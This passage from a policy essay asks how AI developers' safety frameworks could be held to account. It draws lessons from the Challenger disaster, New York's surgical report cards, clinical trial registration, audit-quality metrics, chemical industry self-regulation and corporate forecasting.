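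An AI company could game a scorecard even more easily if the graders looked only at published frameworks, because it could rewrite the document without changing its safety practices. But it might have little reason to do so. Law schools cared about their rank because applicants used it to choose between them. If few customers choose an AI model by its developer's safety grade, a bad grade would lose the developer little business.

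### Not knowing and no longer noticing

Sometimes an organisation benefits from having no results to report. The sociologist Linsey McGoey calls this strategic ignorance, and her book *The Unknowers* (2019) describes how powerful people and institutions use it to escape responsibility. An executive who never received a worrying test result can avoid blame by truthfully denying knowledge of it. Such ignorance can arise without a plan when managers never order a test that nobody has demanded, or when their staff learn which questions are unwelcome.

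One way to detect strategic ignorance is for an outside evaluator to offer to test a company's model for free, under strict security, and to show the results only to the company. A developer that had skipped the test because it was short of staff should be glad to accept, while one that preferred not to know would find a reason to refuse or ask the evaluator not to write anything down.

Organisations can also have the information and stop seeing it as a warning. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings, which kept hot gas inside the booster rockets, had failed in the cold. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had argued against launching. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had sincerely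 believed the launch was safe.

NASA had known about problems with the shuttle's booster joints for years. When engineers found a new sign of trouble, they reported it, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how they tried to repair the joints with heat-resistant putty, and how NASA came to see the risk as acceptable because the shuttle kept returning. At each review, NASA used the damage it had accepted at the previous one as its standard, so the amount it would tolerate gradually increased. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By the eve of the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe, and they did not have enough data.

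In *System Effects*, Vaughan pointed out that something went wrong on every shuttle flight, so the damaged seals stood out much less at the time than they did afterwards. She also described "structural secrecy", in which the division of work keeps people from seeing the whole problem even though nobody is hiding it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found the same pattern in the loss of a second shuttle, which broke up after foam had struck its wing. The board's finding is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

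NASA documented the damage thoroughly but lost sight of its original standard. A dated commitment would help an honest organisation in this position, because it could compare the new limit with the old one. But the comparison has to be with the original text. Zhu points out that an auditor who reads only the current version of an AI company's framework will treat every unannounced change as normal.

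*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers face the same conditions. Companies are under pressure to release models quickly, and each release that goes well makes it harder to argue for caution about the next. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release, and the companies largely define and enforce their own limits. The paper also examines the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which faulty software pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had expanded the software's authority in stages and judged each change acceptable.

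The cases Barkett and colleagues study all ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organisations under similar pressure avoid one. NASA's engineers could also inspect a damaged O-ring, but nobody can measure an AI system's dangerous tendencies so directly. On the other hand, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, AI companies employ many people whose job is to worry about these failures.

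### What would show that a framework has force?

Although a delayed release is the most obvious evidence that a framework affects decisions, a framework can also work without delays if it leads the company to build safeguards before a model needs them. It is more informative to ask which test result would stop the next release, and whether the test could produce that result. Company B would have no good answer. Who makes the decision also matters, and Barkett and colleagues recommend giving the power to halt a release to people who do not report to those under pressure to ship. The buy-back study offers some support for this, since companies carried out more of their plans when the board was less dependent on the chief executive.

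Barkett and colleagues suggest another test, based on when companies revise their frameworks. Revisions should follow new information about safety if a company is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if it is growing used to danger. They concede that the revisions so far fit both explanations. The test may also be hard to apply, because AI companies release models and publish safety findings so often that almost any revision will come soon after both.

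Zhu tried to tell which theory fit better by looking at which changes companies failed to mention. If the people who explain a revision can't keep track of every detail, as structural secrecy implies, they should overlook strengthened and weakened commitments about equally often. If a company uses its framework to gain legitimacy, it should leave out the weakened ones more often. Zhu found this second pattern and took it as support for decoupling, but did not conclude that the omissions were deliberate, since the people who write the explanations may just be enthusiastic about the new measures. About a third of the changes fit Vaughan's account of structural secrecy better, because the company mentioned the general kind of commitment it had changed and left out the details.

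Different developers may need different explanations. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some did it deliberately, while in others it emerged from uncoordinated local decisions.

An organisation can also end up following a policy it adopted for show. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial sites that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Sites were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, or if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it. This suggests that voluntary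 AI frameworks can work, but that they will work better if someone inspects the companies.

Change can also come from inside the organisation. *From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a new budgeting method mainly for appearances. To keep them up, it hired people who understood the method and believed in it. As they gained influence, the agency began to use it. An AI company that publishes a framework to reassure governments may likewise have to hire safety researchers who take it seriously. Whether those researchers gain influence or leave would be evidence about the framework. Barkett and colleagues propose comparing the accounts of researchers who have left AI companies since 2024 with the dates of policy changes and competitive events. Those accounts would need careful handling, since people who resign in protest are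 likely to have a worse opinion of a company than those who stay.

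## What happened when other industries were asked to publish their results?

Surgeons, medical researchers, auditors and chemical companies faced demands to publish their results long before AI developers did, and many objected. Some objections mainly protected the people who made them, while others identified real faults in the proposed record. In several cases, later evidence shows who was right.

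### Codman's end results

People who keep no record of their results can honestly be wrong about them. Most surgeons in Philadelphia once believed that amputations almost always succeeded, according to an 1839 *Editorial* in the city's *Medical Examiner*. Then a colleague published figures from the Pennsylvania Hospital showing that many more patients died than surgeons had thought.

Other doctors knew about their failures and kept quiet. Another old medical *Editorial* complained that colleagues had promised an account of an operation "provided it should be successful". Even distinguished men in secure positions were unwilling to publish deaths that no skill could have prevented, so fear of dismissal can't have been their reason.

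Ernest Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital, wanted hospitals to follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked and, if it had not, to record why, including any mistakes by the surgeon. He called this the "end result" system. He also thought hospitals should promote surgeons for their results instead of their seniority. Massachusetts General refused to assess its surgeons this way, and he resigned in 1914.

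By then Codman was running his own small hospital, where he published his failures along with his successes. *A Study of the "End Result" System* (1918), a review in the journal *The Hospital*, described his summary of 270 cases from four years of work. The reviewer found him extraordinarily frank about which treatments had failed and what had probably gone wrong.

Codman lost his teaching post at Harvard and the chairmanship of a local surgical society, and his hospital had closed by the end of the decade. But a cartoon he unveiled at a public meeting in 1915 may have hurt him more than his record-keeping did. It showed Boston's wealthy patients as an ostrich with its head in the sand, kicking golden eggs to the city's doctors. Colleagues who had no strong opinion about end results could still have resented it.

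The American College of Surgeons took up part of his programme. In 1919 it reported that only 89 of the 692 large hospitals it had inspected met its minimum standard. The college announced the totals and burned the list of hospital names. Its standard dealt mostly with staff meetings, patient records and laboratories, so passing did not show that a hospital's patients recovered.

### Death rates for heart surgery in New York

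In 1990 New York State's health department published the death rate for coronary bypass surgery at each hospital that performed it. The department adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that hospitals wouldn't look bad for taking the most dangerous cases. The newspaper *Newsday* then sued for the figures on individual surgeons.

The department fought the lawsuit. *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics* (Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono, 1996) reports that officials objected because most surgeons performed too few operations in a year for their death rates to be meaningful. The department lost, and *Newsday* published the figures in December 1991. Doctors were furious, and the department's own medical advisers voted overwhelmingly to recommend that hospitals disguise surgeons' identities in the data they sent in, which would have prevented even the department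 from studying individual surgeons.

The objection about small numbers was sound. Suppose a surgeon performs 100 operations a year, each with a 3% risk of death. By luck alone, the surgeon has about an 8% chance of a year with six or more deaths, at least double the true rate, and about a 5% chance of a year with none. A newspaper list of a hundred such surgeons, all equally good, could make roughly eight look dangerous and five look perfect.

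In 1992 the department and the doctors reached a compromise. The state would combine three years of results and name only surgeons who had performed at least 200 operations in one hospital during that time. This kept the record public but made it fairer to the doctors, because over 200 operations the surgeon in the example has only about a 2% chance of appearing at least twice as dangerous as they are.

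Death rates fell while the programme was running. Hannan and colleagues studied all 57,187 patients who had the operation in New York between 1989 and 1992, and found that the death rate dropped from 3.52% to 2.78%. The patients also appeared to be getting sicker, and the rate adjusted for this fell by more, from 4.17% to 2.45%. Hannan and colleagues gave the programme much of the credit, but Massachusetts did about as well without publishing anything. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues) found that the state's adjusted death rate fell by 42% between 1990 and 1994.

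The evidence from other places is also mixed. In *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, Hannan later found lower adjusted death rates in regions that published results or ran formal improvement programmes. New Jersey, the only region to start a programme between 1994 and 1999, was also the only one where the rate fell significantly in those years. This comparison can't separate the effect of publicity from that of hospitals working together to improve. In Cleveland, which had its own reporting scheme, deaths fell no faster than in the rest of Ohio, according to a study summarised in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*.

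### Did doctors turn away the sickest patients?

A surgeon can improve a published death rate by refusing patients who are likely to die. If a hospital operates on 100 people, of whom 80 have a 2% risk of dying in surgery and 20 have a 10% risk, it should expect 3.6 deaths, a rate of 3.6%. If it turns away ten of the sicker patients, its expected rate falls to 2.9%. But if those ten have a 20% risk of dying without the operation, the expected number of deaths among the original 100 rises to 4.6. Adjusting for risk prevents this only if the data include everything that made those ten patients dangerous to operate on, and doctors usually know things about a patient that aren't in the data.

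In a survey reported by American Medical News (2005), more than 83% of the New York cardiologists who responded agreed that publishing results might keep high-risk patients from getting an angioplasty, a procedure that opens a blocked artery from the inside. A New York City heart surgeon replied that a patient might be better off without a doctor who was distracted by a scorecard. The survey is weak evidence by itself, because doctors who dislike being measured have a reason to say that measurement hurts patients.

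Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested the claim with the medical records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. They compared New York and Pennsylvania, which began publishing surgeons' results in 1992, with other states. They also compared bypass patients with heart-attack patients, because nearly everyone who survives the first minutes of a heart attack goes to hospital, whatever doctors prefer. If the report cards had no effect on which patients surgeons accepted, the two groups should have followed similar trends.

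In the two states that published results, bypass patients became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to bypass patients elsewhere, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Heart-attack patients showed no such change. Healthier people received more bypasses and benefited little, while sicker people had fewer angioplasties and longer waits. Among the sicker heart-attack patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with a usual rate of 9.4%. The evidence that more of them died was weaker, because the increase appeared in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

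When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had the operation, they too found that the death rate had fallen, by about one percentage point. They thought this was because surgeons were choosing healthier patients.

Defenders of the report cards have two good replies. First, California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* reported a Duke University study finding that the share of elderly New Yorkers leaving the state for a bypass fell from 12.5% to 11.3% between 1987 and 1992. That share should have risen if New York's surgeons had been turning many people away, but the study ended in the year the state began its regular reports on named surgeons. Second, Hannan and colleagues found that New York's patients were getting sicker. Hospitals could have produced that trend by recording more illnesses, but Chassin and colleagues reported that audits of the medical records found no significant exaggeration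 of risk.

Dranove and colleagues still have the stronger case on selection, because their data included patients who never had surgery. They were more cautious about the long run, since they had at most four years of data and surgeons might later improve or leave. They also found that the sickest patients were increasingly going to teaching hospitals, which is what a useful report card should achieve. They suggested reporting on everyone with a disease instead of everyone who has an operation, so that a hospital could not improve its figures by refusing to operate. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research and found modest improvements in some outcomes, along with a risk that surgeons avoid difficult cases.

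### Who lost from the report cards?

Patients did not desert hospitals with bad scores, though doctors had also feared they would. Chassin and colleagues reported that hospitals with significantly high death rates treated 8.7% of New York's bypass patients in 1989 and 9.5% in 1993. The ratings would have been worth using. The Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings* (2006) described a study of 31 hospitals in which patients of highly rated surgeons or hospitals were about half as likely to die as patients of poorly rated ones.

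The same study, *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system*, found that the surgeons with the worst records were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report came out. This fits the career models well, since poor performers had the most to fear from the record. It also suggests that a published score can matter through colleagues, employers or pride even when customers ignore it.

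Under political pressure, the professional society of British heart surgeons issued a report in 2003 that named every consultant heart surgeon but left out their death rates. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients referred for consideration of surgery* notes that the report showed only whether each surgeon met the society's standard. The standard was to fall within the 99.99% confidence interval around the national average, so only an extremely bad result would count as a failure. Small samples justify some margin for luck, but one this wide also hid large differences between surgeons who passed. The *Guardian* newspaper then obtained the death rates under the Freedom of Information Act and published them.

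### Naming the result in advance

Researchers who run clinical trials can make a trial look successful by choosing which result to report. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one measure. A trial with twenty independent measures then has about a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent benefit. Trial registration limits this by making researchers publicly declare a main outcome before they know the results.

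A 1997 American law led to a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and leading medical journals later refused to publish trials that had not been registered in advance. Some drug companies wanted to delay releasing certain details, including the main outcome each trial would measure, because of a real commercial worry that rivals could learn about their plans. But a registry without the main outcome would have been nearly useless for catching researchers who changed it, and the journals insisted that it be included.

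*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute before and after it became normal to register trials in advance. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered, and only 2 (8%) found such a benefit. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other measure of heart health, so almost half might have looked successful if the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards.

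Something other than registration could have caused part of the fall. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a change in placebo use, since about 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. They did not claim that registration was the cause. Both the 57% and the 8% look unusual compared with very large trials in general. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 such trials, and 33 of them, or about 28%, significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

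Researchers are also slow to publish results even when the law requires it. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that of 4,209 trials whose results were due, 41% reported within the one-year deadline and 64% had reported at all. Regulators could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had never done so.

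The pattern of delays suggests a shortage of staff, though fear of bad news may also explain some of it. Drug companies met the deadline more often than universities and hospitals did, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few. If fear were the main cause, companies with billions of dollars at stake on a drug should have been among the slowest.

### The rule that audit firms defeated

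Auditors check companies' accounts on behalf of shareholders, who can seldom tell whether an audit was any good. In 2008, a US Treasury advisory committee recommended that the regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), consider making audit firms publish measures of quality. The PCAOB, a non-profit corporation that Congress set up after the Enron scandal, proposed a rule in April 2024, cut the number of areas covered from eleven to eight, and adopted the rule on 21 November 2024. Firms would report on matters such as staff workloads, training, experience and turnover, and on how often their clients had later restated their accounts (PCAOB, 2024).

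The large firms objected strongly. PwC (2024) argued that investors would draw the wrong conclusions from numbers without context. For example, if investors saw that auditors had done only 65% of the work before the client's financial year ended, they could not tell whether the auditors had planned badly or responded well to a change. EY (2025) pointed out that a partner whose workload dropped because of a family matter would have to disclose something private or let readers suspect the worst. It also expected firms to start managing their numbers to avoid looking like an "outlier". RSM (2024) doubted that anyone could compare firms whose clients differed so much in size.

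Many of these objections were reasonable. Most of the proposed metrics measured the effort that went into an audit, and the regulator itself called them imperfect proxies for quality. A firm could raise its training hours without improving its audits. But the objections apply less to restatements, which at least show that accounts the firm had approved needed correcting.

PwC and EY wanted to give the detailed figures to audit committees, the groups of company directors who hire and oversee the auditor, rather than publish them. These directors have more context than the public, but they also chose the firm, so a poor score would embarrass them too. Both firms already published some figures voluntarily, and PwC's annual report contained more than 20. The firm decides what to measure in such a report and how to explain it, and PwC acknowledged that some investors dismissed these reports as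 marketing. Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter to the SEC Supporting PCAOBs Standardized Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024) answered that the firms were underestimating investors.

The audit industry had allies in its concerns about the metrics. The Center for Audit Quality (2024), which represents audit firms, counted concerns from more than 70% of commenters. WICPA's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics* (2025) noted that accountants also warned that the cost could drive smaller firms out of auditing public companies.

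The rule needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, but the SEC's commissioners never voted on it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) had adopted the rule just after Donald Trump won the presidential election. It filed the rule on 22 November 2024 and withdrew it on 11 February 2025, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (2025). Ho (2025), in *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules*, reported that the PCAOB had consulted the SEC and hoped to write versions that the SEC's new leaders would approve.

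Nobody can say whether the metrics would have misled investors, because no firm ever had to publish them. EY had asked for more study and pilot testing, which would have helped settle this. The regulator refused a pilot, partly because it would cause delay, but ended up without a rule too. In June 2026, nearly eighteen years after the idea first came up, it again asked the public whether firms should report such metrics (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*).

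### Chemical companies that promised to do better

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Chemical companies faced the prospect of much stricter laws. The American industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme already running in Canada, and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on areas such as pollution and safety, and assessed their own progress. The association published only combined results, so outsiders could not see which members were falling behind.

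Outsiders could judge the Responsible Care programme only because a separate 1986 law made American factories report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released, and the government published the figures for every plant. Andrew King and Michael Lenox used these figures in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) to compare members with other chemical companies. Members had tended to pollute more than others in their sectors before they joined, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members.

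Companies that expected trouble may have been the keenest to join, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to allow for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) by comparing similar plants, and still found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity. King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. A company could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and do little, which is decoupling much like the unfulfilled share buy-backs.

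In the mid-2000s the association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, which made it harder to join and do nothing. But the certificates covered procedures rather than pollution, the weakness Power saw in auditing generally. So the government's figures on each plant remained the better guide to how much members polluted.

### Few releases and rare disasters

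New York could score its surgeons because they performed hundreds of similar operations and a few per cent of the patients died. An AI developer releases a handful of major models a year, each different from the last, and the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent should be extremely rare. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster with each release, and a careless one has a 1% chance. After ten releases, the careful developer has about a 99% chance of a clean record and the careless one has about a 90% chance. The public would learn almost nothing from the two records about which developer is safer.

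Small samples mostly made good surgeons afraid of looking bad, but with AI disasters they are more likely to make a careless company look good. A scorecard that counted only disasters would therefore be a poor one, though few developers would have any interest in raising that objection. The problem is much smaller for frequent events, such as safeguards that miss their planned date or users who get around a model's refusals. Those counts would need adjusting, as surgeons' death rates did, because a company with a billion users will face more attempts at misuse than one with a million.

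AI companies could easily game their published results, as hospitals can. *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day Surgical Mortality Metric* notes that hospitals can improve their figures by transferring patients or changing how they classify an operation. Similarly, an AI company could call a new model a minor update if its framework required full testing only for major ones. The remedy that Dranove and colleagues proposed for hospitals would also help with AI. A company could report on every large model it trains, including those it uses only internally, so that it could not choose which ones count.

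Avoiding risk has different consequences in AI, however. A surgeon who refuses a dangerous operation may leave the patient to die. When a developer holds back a dangerous model, people lose whatever good it would have done, but preventing such releases is the purpose of a safety framework. Risk avoidance, the most serious harm found with surgical report cards, could therefore be partly a benefit in AI, provided that the developer avoids the dangerous release and not just the test that would have revealed the danger.

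Advance registration may be the easiest of these practices to copy, because it is useful even for a single release. Before testing a model, a developer could publish which version it will test, how it will run the test and what score would stop the release. It has to make these decisions anyway, so publishing them would take little work. The developer could still keep dangerous test questions secret. A company that planned to test only a version trained to refuse such questions would have to say so while outsiders still had time to object.

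Developers will sometimes have good reasons to object to a particular measure. New York's doctors were right about small samples, and they eventually accepted a better measure that the public could still read. The audit firms also had good arguments, but they wanted to send the detailed figures to the directors who had hired them. When an AI developer calls a scorecard misleading, readers may learn more about its motives from what it proposes instead, and who would be allowed to see the results, than from the complaint.

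## Do companies keep and score their forecasts?

Catastrophes are too rare to show which AI developers are careful, but a developer's leaders could make dozens of smaller predictions every year, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by June or whether a safeguard will be ready on time. If leaders fear exposure, we should expect them to avoid keeping a log of these predictions more than any other record.

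### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an executive makes ten predictions, gives each an 80% chance, and sees six come true. Each hit adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and each miss adds (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64, so the score is

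(6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28.

If the executive had said 60% each time, the score would have been

(6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the confident executive's score. The squaring also rewards honesty, because someone who believes an event has a 60% chance gets the best expected score by saying 60%. Exaggerating to impress investors or hedging would make the expected score worse.

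Ten predictions are too few to show that a forecaster is bad. Even a forecaster whose 80% predictions come true 80% of the time in the long run has about a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right out of ten. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Dan Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus, told Collier in *Behind the scenes* that the best forecasts about the future of AI are not much better than chance, while those about the economy can be nearly perfect. An AI executive's score would therefore mean little unless other people had answered the same questions at the same time.

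### Betting markets inside companies

Some companies have run prediction markets like those Hanson tried to sell. Employees trade contracts on whether an event will happen. If a contract pays $1 when it does, a price of 60 cents suggests a 60% chance. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied three of the largest, at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes chemicals and paper.

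Google let every employee bet, and the questions were mainly about whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time. Successful traders won tickets for a quarterly raffle with $10,000 in prizes. Ford invited only staff with relevant expertise, who predicted weekly car sales and which new features would appeal to focus groups. Koch chose 58 people to predict events outside the company, such as commodity prices and elections, and 57 took part. Participants won no money, but Koch publicised the names of the most successful.

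At Ford, the prediction market's sales forecasts had an average squared error 25% lower than the company expert's, although the sample was small and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The markets at Google and Koch also beat the experts who had set the ranges for employees to bet on, but those experts may not have tried as hard as Ford's.

Employees who traded in internal prediction markets were too optimistic at Google, and at Ford when they predicted which features would be popular. At Google, people working on a project and their friends made about a tenth of the trades and tended to bet on good news. More experienced traders bet against the general optimism, which had disappeared by the end of the study. An AI developer that kept a forecast log might also get overly optimistic forecasts, because the people who know most about a safeguard are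 usually the ones building it.

Cowgill had helped create Google's market and later received financial support from the company, so he was not a neutral judge. But other firms had similar results. Abramowicz and Henderson (2007) reported in *Prediction Markets for Corporate Governance* that a market at Hewlett-Packard beat the official sales forecast 15 out of 16 times in one experiment and 6 out of 10 times in another. They also noted that companies had used these markets only to inform their own decision-makers, and suggested releasing the forecasts to investors.

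### Why did most of the markets close?

More than two dozen well-known companies have tried prediction markets, and most soon stopped. In October 2021, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland of the forecasting group Samotsvety tried to explain why in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, written for Upstart, a lending company that was considering a market of its own. They advised against it, though they were much more confident that corporate prediction markets fail to catch on than they were in their explanations for it.

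Hanson's explanation is that accurate forecasts embarrass managers and take away their excuses. Yagudin and colleagues gave more weight to practical problems. If 20 employees, each costing the company $50 to $500 an hour, spend one to four hours on a question, the answer costs $1,000 to $40,000, which may be more than it is worth. A forecast that a project will be late is useless if managers would have taken the same steps to speed it up anyway.

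Good forecasting questions are also hard to write. "Who will control the US Senate?" is ambiguous if the parties tie or an independent senator sides with one of them. If an AI company asked "Will the safeguards be ready by June?", its staff would disagree about what counts as ready. Michael Story, who runs the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, adds that a precise question is often the wrong one. A government wants to know how worried it should be about North Korea, but forecasters need something like whether a missile will fly more than 900 miles by a certain date. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, he puts the cost of a company scheme at six figures or more.

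Story says leaders often come to him eager to start a market and that he nearly always talks them out of it. This is only weak evidence against Hanson, because managers who ask a forecaster for help are probably less afraid of forecasts than most. Story and Samotsvety also offer alternatives to company markets.

The two explanations partly overlap. Yagudin and colleagues listed social disruption among the likely causes, partly meaning that a market would make it obvious that most managers predict less well than their confidence suggests. They also worried about morale, since many employees lose in a market and some gain a reason to hope that a colleague's project fails.

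Google's experience fits the practical explanation better. Its first prediction market covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals, and the company displayed the prices on its internal home page. For six quarters in a row, Google failed to hire a senior executive for an important project, and employees had bet heavily against a hire. A senior executive told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", to laughter. The market had embarrassed Google's leaders in front of the whole company, but they used it to fix the problem, changing their plans for the job and filling it that quarter.

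That market lapsed after its main supporters left Google. The company started a second one in 2020 and collected more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees. Staff who spoke to the blogger Scott Alexander for *Mantic Monday* saw no sign that executives gave it much attention. If executives had feared the market, they would have had more reason to close it than to ignore it. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, said the law had limited the first market. The company most wanted forecasts about secrets such as acquisitions, but any employee who saw the price would have had inside information.

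Companies buy software that forecasts staff turnover and project schedules, which suggests that managers don't object to forecasting itself. Hanson could reply that few people see the software's forecasts, and a wrong one embarrasses the supplier rather than a manager.

### A market that was already built

American intelligence agencies provide a better test, because someone else had already paid for their prediction market. A government research agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence launched it on the agencies' classified network in 2010, and 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts there.

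Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the US intelligence community's prediction market with ordinary intelligence reports. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports, posted them as questions on the market, and asked experienced analysts to translate the reports' words into probabilities. The market was more accurate. A reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019), pointed out that the market's forecasters had volunteered, so they may have been better at forecasting than the average analyst. The need to translate the reports shows how hard it was to hold the analysts who wrote them accountable for their forecasts.

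Hardly anyone used the market's forecasts. One official estimated that analysts cited them in only 10 to 20 finished reports before the funding ran out in 2020. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 people who knew about the market or a related project. They classed 60% of the answers as about bureaucratic politics, 56% as about decision-makers' lack of interest, 48% as about ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were, and only 8% as about difficulty of use.

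This supports Hanson less than it first appears to. One interviewee did guess that middle-ranking officials would be apprehensive "because it would create accounts of where they were inaccurate", and another said that analysts often fear second-guessing. But the "bureaucratic politics" category also included people who said that no office was responsible for the market, or that analysts had nothing to gain from citing it. Only a few of the 25 clearly described fear of exposure. Samotin and colleagues also took these figures from answers about how to make future projects last, not about why this one failed. Many of the interviewees had worked on forecasting projects, and Story suspects that supporters of such projects find it comforting to blame bureaucrats.

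Lack of interest is probably the best explanation for what happened to the intelligence market, and cost and low value for what happened to the company markets. Fear seems to have played a smaller part. Some interviewees thought few big decisions depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%, and one analyst had assumed the forecasters didn't have enough to do.

These practical problems are much less serious for a leader's forecast log. A chief executive could write down ten probabilities in an afternoon, without the traders, prizes and steady supply of questions that a market needs. A government deciding how far to trust an AI company's safety claims would also care a great deal whether the company's past claims had been right, even though an intelligence officer may not care whether a risk is 20% or 40%.

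### When companies stop forecasting their profits

Many public companies already issue "earnings guidance", a prediction of their own profits, and investors learn within months whether it was right.

*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 in depth. About 81% of those surveyed gave analysts some guidance. Most of those interviewed guided analysts to a figure below the company's internal target so that the results would pleasantly surprise them. An AI company could do the same with a forecast log by predicting that its safeguards would be ready in December when its staff expected September. The Brier score discourages this if the log gives a probability for each date, but a log of promised dates alone would encourage it.

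Graham and colleagues also found that managers avoid setting disclosure precedents that will be hard to maintain. Their caution is sensible, because if a company issues eight quarterly forecasts and then skips the ninth, investors will suspect bad news. An adviser quoted in Kiplinger's *Why You Should Pay Attention to Company Guidance* compared guidance to smoking, saying it is easier not to start than to quit.

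Public forecasts can also distort decisions. Graham and colleagues asked executives to imagine a profitable project that would reduce this quarter's earnings. On average, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still meet analysts' expectations, and at 59% if it would just miss them. Executives at companies that gave a lot of guidance were more reluctant to miss expectations than those at companies that gave little. Similarly, an AI company's chief executive who had publicly predicted that a safeguard would be ready by June might declare it ready in June when it wasn't, so outsiders would need to check the safeguard as well as the date.

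*To Guide or Not to Guide?* (Houston, Lev and Tucker, 2008) compared 222 American firms that stopped giving quarterly forecasts between 2002 and early 2005 with 676 that continued. The main reason for stopping was poor performance. The firms that stopped had falling earnings, had missed analysts' expectations more often, and had worse prospects. For example, the computer maker Dell stopped giving quarterly forecasts after missing its own revenue predictions in three of the previous four quarters. It argued that its competitors didn't give forecasts either.

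Houston and colleagues found that firms that stopped giving guidance did not appreciably increase their long-term investment, and published less about their future in other ways. Both findings count against what critics of guidance claim, which is that it makes managers think too much about the next quarter, and that a company that drops it can invest for the long term and tell investors more about its strategy. Analysts' forecasts of the firms' earnings also became less accurate. Most of the firms never announced that they were stopping.

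Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal studied 96 companies that announced they would stop giving quarterly earnings guidance. According to Houston and colleagues, that study also found poor performance beforehand, although only the evidence from share prices was strong, and found that investors reacted badly to the announcement. Chen and colleagues counted words in press releases and concluded that the companies then published more about the future, whereas Houston and colleagues classified what companies said in several kinds of document and found a decline. The samples also differed, since a company that openly explains its decision may have less to hide than one that goes quiet.

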